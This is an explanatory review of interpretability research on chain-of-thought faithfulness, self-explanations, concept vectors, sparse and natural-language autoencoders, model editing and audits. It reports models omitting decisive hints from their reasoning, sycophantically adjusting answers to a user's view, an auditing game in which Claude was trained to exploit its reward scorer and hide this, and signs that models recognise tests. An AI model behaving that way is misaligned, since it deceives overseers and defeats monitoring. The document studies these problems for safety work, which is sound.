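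Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on the same six kinds of hint and found rates of mention from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The rate also depended on how mentions were identified, with three ways of classifying the same answers giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the hint test. They argue that any account in words must leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but still faithful in what it includes. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed another test. For example, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer, so the model had been using it.

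They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Incompleteness may therefore explain some of the omissions, but it is a weak explanation for those involving less conspicuous hints. A person monitoring a model also normally sees only one chain of thought, and will misjudge the answer if the decisive factor is missing from it, whatever the reason for the omission.

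### Training models to reveal what influenced them

In February 2026 Hase returned to the problem the post had left open. Hase and Potts (2026), both at Stanford University, used simulatability as a training signal in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their model answers a question with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the same question without it. An observer, again a language model, reads the hinted question and the model's chain of thought and answer, then predicts the model's answer without the hint.

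If the observer's prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain to acknowledge the hint's influence, trying up to ten times to get the observer to predict correctly. Training then makes faithful chains more likely and unfaithful ones less likely. It also discourages the model from attributing its answer to a hint that had no effect, because this misleads the observer too.

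Nobody has to write a reference explanation for this, because the signal comes from the model's own behavior. The model may keep following hints as long as its explanations reveal that it does. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also scores explanations by how well they support prediction, gives the example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse any prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. That would be a poor policy, but an accurate description of it would help an auditor.

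Hase and Potts measured success by how often the observer detects a hint's influence when there was one and how often it correctly finds none. The score is the square root of the product of these two rates, so an observer that always suspects the hint gets zero. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On SNLI, the observer detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

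Training also improved scores on kinds of hint it had not included, and usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by only one or two points. Instructions alone helped much less. The best prompt, which described the test to the model, raised Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat their husband's last donut, and says they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no, without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that the act was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no.

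The method worked far less well on ordinary changes to a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. On these changes, the observer's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from the model answering more consistently rather than from better chains of thought. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite the contrast as evidence that strong results with hints may overstate how well a method works in general.

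One possible reason is that a model may be unable to predict how a question will change, and therefore which of its reasons to report. In a further experiment, Hase and Potts put the hint only in the second question, so the model had to predict which hint to discuss, and it often discussed the wrong one. Training also largely failed with hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The score for those hints rose from 53 to 57, while the score for hints in favor of an answer rose from 34 to 72.

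### Evidence that self-explanations help

Hint tests check whether an explanation omits one particular influence, so a model could fail them and still give explanations that are useful in general. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the general usefulness of explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Because the observer is predicting the answer to a different question, an explanation cannot succeed merely by restating the original answer.

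Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the result is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, every model's explanations helped, with results between 11% and 37%. The gain could not have reached 100%, because models do not always give the same answer twice. For one model, even a perfect observer would have reached only 78%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this randomness instead of relying on single runs.

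A model's own explanations also helped consistently more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, but only by two to four points. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The other model's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit did not require self-knowledge.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas (a 6% gain) and most on predicting diabetes (43%).

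*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that people, too, predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions more accurately with these explanations. This is more encouraging than most of the results in Hase and Bansal's study of students. Language models acting as observers also improved, a weaker one by about 30 points and a stronger one, which had predicted better without explanations, by about 15. Explanations written after the answer worked about as well as chains of thought. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that observers can bypass the explanations, so automated results of this kind need some caution.

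Mayne and colleagues tested only routine judgments, so it is less clear how well models can explain their stranger behavior. Karvonen and colleagues searched real conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Three tools that describe a model's internal activations did not help an observer predict the effects of such edits better than it could from the conversation alone.

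Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their response. The models improved on prompts from unfamiliar sources and on hint tests, which were not part of their training. Hase and Potts had seen no such transfer between hints and ordinary changes to a question. A yes-or-no answer helps only someone who already suspects the cause, but training the models to name the cause in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.

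## Reading and repairing models, 2017 to 2026

A bank could examine a model's internal activations instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. Of the methods for doing this, Hase and Shen were most excited by those that match representations to "really clear-cut human concepts". Some of these methods need people to supply examples of each concept, which Hase and Shen thought was worth the effort. Once researchers knew which concepts a model represents, they could study how it uses them.

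The paper Hase and Shen highlighted, *Translating Neuralese* (2017), studies artificial agents that learn to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of numbers. Its method translates a message into the human phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about the sender's situation. With these translations, simulated games between agents and recorded human players had results close to those of games between two agents.

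### Concepts as directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras. The researcher would:

1. Collect about 30 pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer.
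3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, check whether a tiny step along v raises the classifier's zebra score. If a is the photograph's activations and h(a) the zebra score, the score rises when ∇h(a) · v > 0.
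5. Divide the number of photographs where the score rises by the total number.

If the score rises for 80 of 100 zebras, the TCAV score is 0.8. Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with new random pictures and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. The TCAV score measures how often a step helps, but not how much, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra would score 1.

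TCAV confirmed that stripes matter for classifying zebras and the color red for classifying fire engines. It could also reveal bias. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. In a test with a known answer, they printed class names as captions on training pictures, and some of the resulting models relied on the captions while others did not. TCAV scores matched how much the models relied on the captions in the two classes shown. Saliency maps often highlighted captions that a model was ignoring, which misled the people who looked at them.

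In an August 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase said a lasting lesson from this line of work was that models represent features as directions across many neurons. But Hase added that a different set of striped pictures can produce a different direction for stripes. TCAV also finds only the concepts that someone thinks to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

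Researchers can look for unexpected concepts by studying what makes each neuron respond. One paper that Hase and Shen summarized found a neuron that responded to a fairly coherent concept, bodies of water that were not blue, and another that responded to operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. A likely reason for such mixtures is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons because each feature is a direction and the directions overlap slightly. In the interview, Hase gave the example of 1,000 features in a space of 784 neurons.

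A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how it works. The autoencoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero, and then uses z to compute a reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z),

where λ sets how heavily to penalize the use of many entries. Each entry has its own direction, which researchers call a feature. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, but somebody has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. Hase described this step to Filan as "an art" and "hardly a science", because people looking at five or ten examples tend to find patterns that already make sense to them.

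Sparse autoencoders have done poorly against simpler methods on several practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used them to detect concepts in activations when training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled or different from the test data. They expected readable features to help most under these conditions. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

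Another use is steering, in which researchers turn a feature up to change what the model writes. In the AxBench benchmark, a model must follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as baseball. A language model acting as judge gives 0 to 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and a zero on any of these makes the combined score zero. *Position* (2025) reports that steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. It argues that these tasks all begin with a known concept, whereas the strength of autoencoders is finding concepts that nobody has specified.

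Jørgensen and Hansen thought that poor labels had caused much of the failure. They relabeled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several topics, steering then roughly matched AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. This is the strongest recent result in favor of sparse autoencoders for steering, but it applies to features they had selected for matching a tag well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts.

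### Putting activations into words

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly, without labeling features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model that receives another model's activations and a question about them. Its training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions, predicting neighboring text, and answering questions about the other model's instructions. But an auditor has to know what to ask, and the question can suggest an answer.

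Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the question. They make two modified copies of a model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training improves both copies until the reconstruction is close. To measure success, the researchers use

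1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation),

which reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, because some early runs without this step produced garbled descriptions that the second copy could still decode.

To test whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

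The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to trust claims that recur at several neighboring words.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but a description can do that without being true, much as a library code identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear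 classifiers classified the same activations better.

Šekrst and Geld are right about what the training rewards, so separate tests have to show whether these descriptions are useful. The best result so far is from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One symptom was that it put chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to discover the reason for the odd behavior. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the descriptions but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the reason for the behavior. The improvement is large, but auditors with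 the descriptions still failed in most attempts.

The descriptions have helped less with ordinary behavior. Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools did not help an observer predict how editing a prompt would affect the response. When an edit did change the response, the descriptions explicitly included a cause in only 0.6% of cases, so an auditor who reads that a concept is present still has to guess its effect.

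In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore held information missing from the model's answers. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen3-8B by reading the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may not need the activations for such questions.

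All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved early in training. Some later declined while reconstruction kept improving, which supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones made the descriptions considerably more accurate when done near the end of training, but made them vague when done throughout.

### Finding and fixing errors

Hase and Shen said that arguably every paper on a debugging method should compare it with CheckList, a 2020 tool for writing simple tests of language models. CheckList needs no access to a model's internals. Some of its tests check a basic skill. Others change an input in a way that should either leave the output unchanged or shift it in a known direction, such as adding "not" to a film review.

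In a study of 18 practitioners, those who used CheckList for two hours found about three times as many bugs as those who worked without it. A Microsoft team also spent five hours testing its own sentiment classifier with CheckList and found many new bugs, even though the classifier had already been tested extensively, including with public feedback. The study did not compare CheckList with explanation methods, so it can't show which is better, but its results indicate how much a debugging method must achieve to justify the extra work of looking inside a model.

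Once people have found an error, they might try to correct it by explaining the right answer to the model. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, gave a model explanations of similar past cases along with each new input. On an artificial task they designed, this method reached more than 95% accuracy, compared with less than 65% for models without explanations. It did not improve results on three existing datasets, including *e-SNLI*. Hase and Bansal suspected that those datasets lacked at least one of the conditions the method needs.

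Another approach is to edit the model's weights. Kevin Meng, David Bau and others developed ROME, a method that changes individual facts in a model, such as which country Paris is the capital of. They chose where to edit using causal tracing. They copied activations from a run in which the model recalls a fact into a run in which it does not, and noted which layers restored the right answer. Those layers seemed to store the fact and to be the obvious place to change it.

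Hase and three colleagues tested this reasoning on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). One of the colleagues, Been Kim, had led the work on TCAV. Hase told Filan that tracing located about 20% of facts in later layers, so the team expected edits to those layers to work better for those facts, but edits to earlier layers still did. The correlation between where tracing located a fact and where editing succeeded was zero.

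Hase suggested that each layer adds information to a running total that later layers use, so an edit can insert a new fact before or after the place where the old one seemed to be. He admitted that this is speculative and does not fit well with evidence that the order of layers matters.

*Behemoth* (2026), which tests editing on models trained on invented facts, suggests that the best location also depends on the editing method. Patching, which uses the same copying of activations, pointed to the first block of layers for the words that name a fact's subject, and ROME worked best there. Fine-tuning worked best on the last blocks, whose importance patching partly missed. This is compatible with Hase's result, because tracing can correctly identify which layers are good to edit in general without helping to choose a layer for a particular fact. The *Behemoth* finding undermines the hope that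 locating a concept inside a model will be enough to show how to repair it.

### Explaining agents

Hase and Shen thought that explaining agents raised questions of its own. A loan classifier makes one decision at a time, whereas an agent takes a series of actions, some of which may be part of a plan that succeeds only much later. An explanation has to cover the agent's plans and the order of its actions, and separate what the agent takes to be true from what it does to reach a goal. All of this is harder when several agents act together. Hase and Shen called explaining agents "plausibly the most important subarea of interpretability research" for people concerned with long-term safety and existential risk.

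Much of the early evidence was weak. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. Hase and Shen report that the review covered 46 claims in 11 papers, and that researchers had checked only 7% of the claims, about three, against additional or more direct evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three popular claims by altering the games. In Breakout, players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball, and good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. One claim was that the agent understands tunnels, because saliency maps highlight them. The highlighting disappeared when the researchers moved the tunnel, the ball or the paddle, or flipped the whole screen. All three claims turned out to be false or too general.

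*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), also in the post, did test its interpretation directly. The researchers had found a feature that seemed to recognize buzzsaws, a hazard in the game CoinRun. When they set the feature to zero, the agent failed far more often because of buzzsaws and no more often for other reasons. So editing a model based on an interpretation can work, at least for a clear visual feature in a small agent.

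Explanations have also helped people predict what agents will do, but only slightly. In the study that Hase and Shen highlighted, 120 people watched an agent play StarCraft and could ask why it had or had not taken an action. People made about one more correct prediction in 16 when the answers traced the action through its later effects than when they only named a relevant variable.

### Use in model audits

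Hase and Shen wanted researchers to rely on interpretability in their everyday work, but concluded that "we are not there yet". Some organizations were already using explanations. In a 2020 interview study that Hase and Shen summarized, 30 people from such organizations mentioned feature importance most often. They typically showed it to their own engineers before releasing a model.

By 2026, interpretability had helped developers trace a fault in at least one well-documented case. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to one such conversation. Its descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian.

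The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched it. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because they could have found none. Bazzani and Mossing report that auditors later used the method on Claude Opus 4.8 too. These accounts come from people working at or with Anthropic, and it is unclear from a few successes how often the descriptions mislead auditors.

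Anthropic has also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The descriptions showed such signs in 16% of tests for destructive coding, although the model never mentioned suspecting a test, and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that it could be a response to artificial wording or a benchmark's format. If the model is only reacting to such cues, auditors have less reason to think its good behavior is an act.

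### Hase's later priorities

By the 2024 interview, Hase thought the best argument for interpretability was that ordinary testing cannot cover every situation in which people will use a model. Researchers were still building tools that might catch safety failures, and Hase wanted to judge those tools by whether they help with a task, such as debugging or editing a model. Hase also favored tests with known answers, in which researchers design a network to reason in a particular way and then check whether a method can detect that reasoning. The later auditing game is a test of this kind.

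Hase warned Filan that researchers might study small mechanisms forever and never reach a level of description that keeps up with new models. He also warned that they might treat models as too human and too rational, and forget how strange models are.

In 2026 the research funder Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a pilot program on interpretability, due by 26 May. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. Its staff page for Peter Hase lists work on the interpretability program among Hase's duties, but the organization issued the call itself and did not present it as Hase's personal views.

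The call is much narrower than the 2021 post. Schmidt Sciences wants methods to detect and reduce deceptive behavior in language models, which it defines as a contradiction between a model's statements or actions and what the model internally represents as true or best. Work on sparse autoencoders qualifies only if it evaluates their effect on monitoring or steering. New tools should outperform methods that have no access to a model's weights. Hase and Shen had asked for a similar comparison with CheckList. Schmidt Sciences also invites negative results showing where ordinary fine-tuning consistently works better.

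According to the call, the best current way to detect deceptive behavior is supervised probing, which trains a classifier on labeled activations, as in the third step of TCAV. The call also says that no detector yet works for every kind of deception, and no steering method yet makes models completely truthful.
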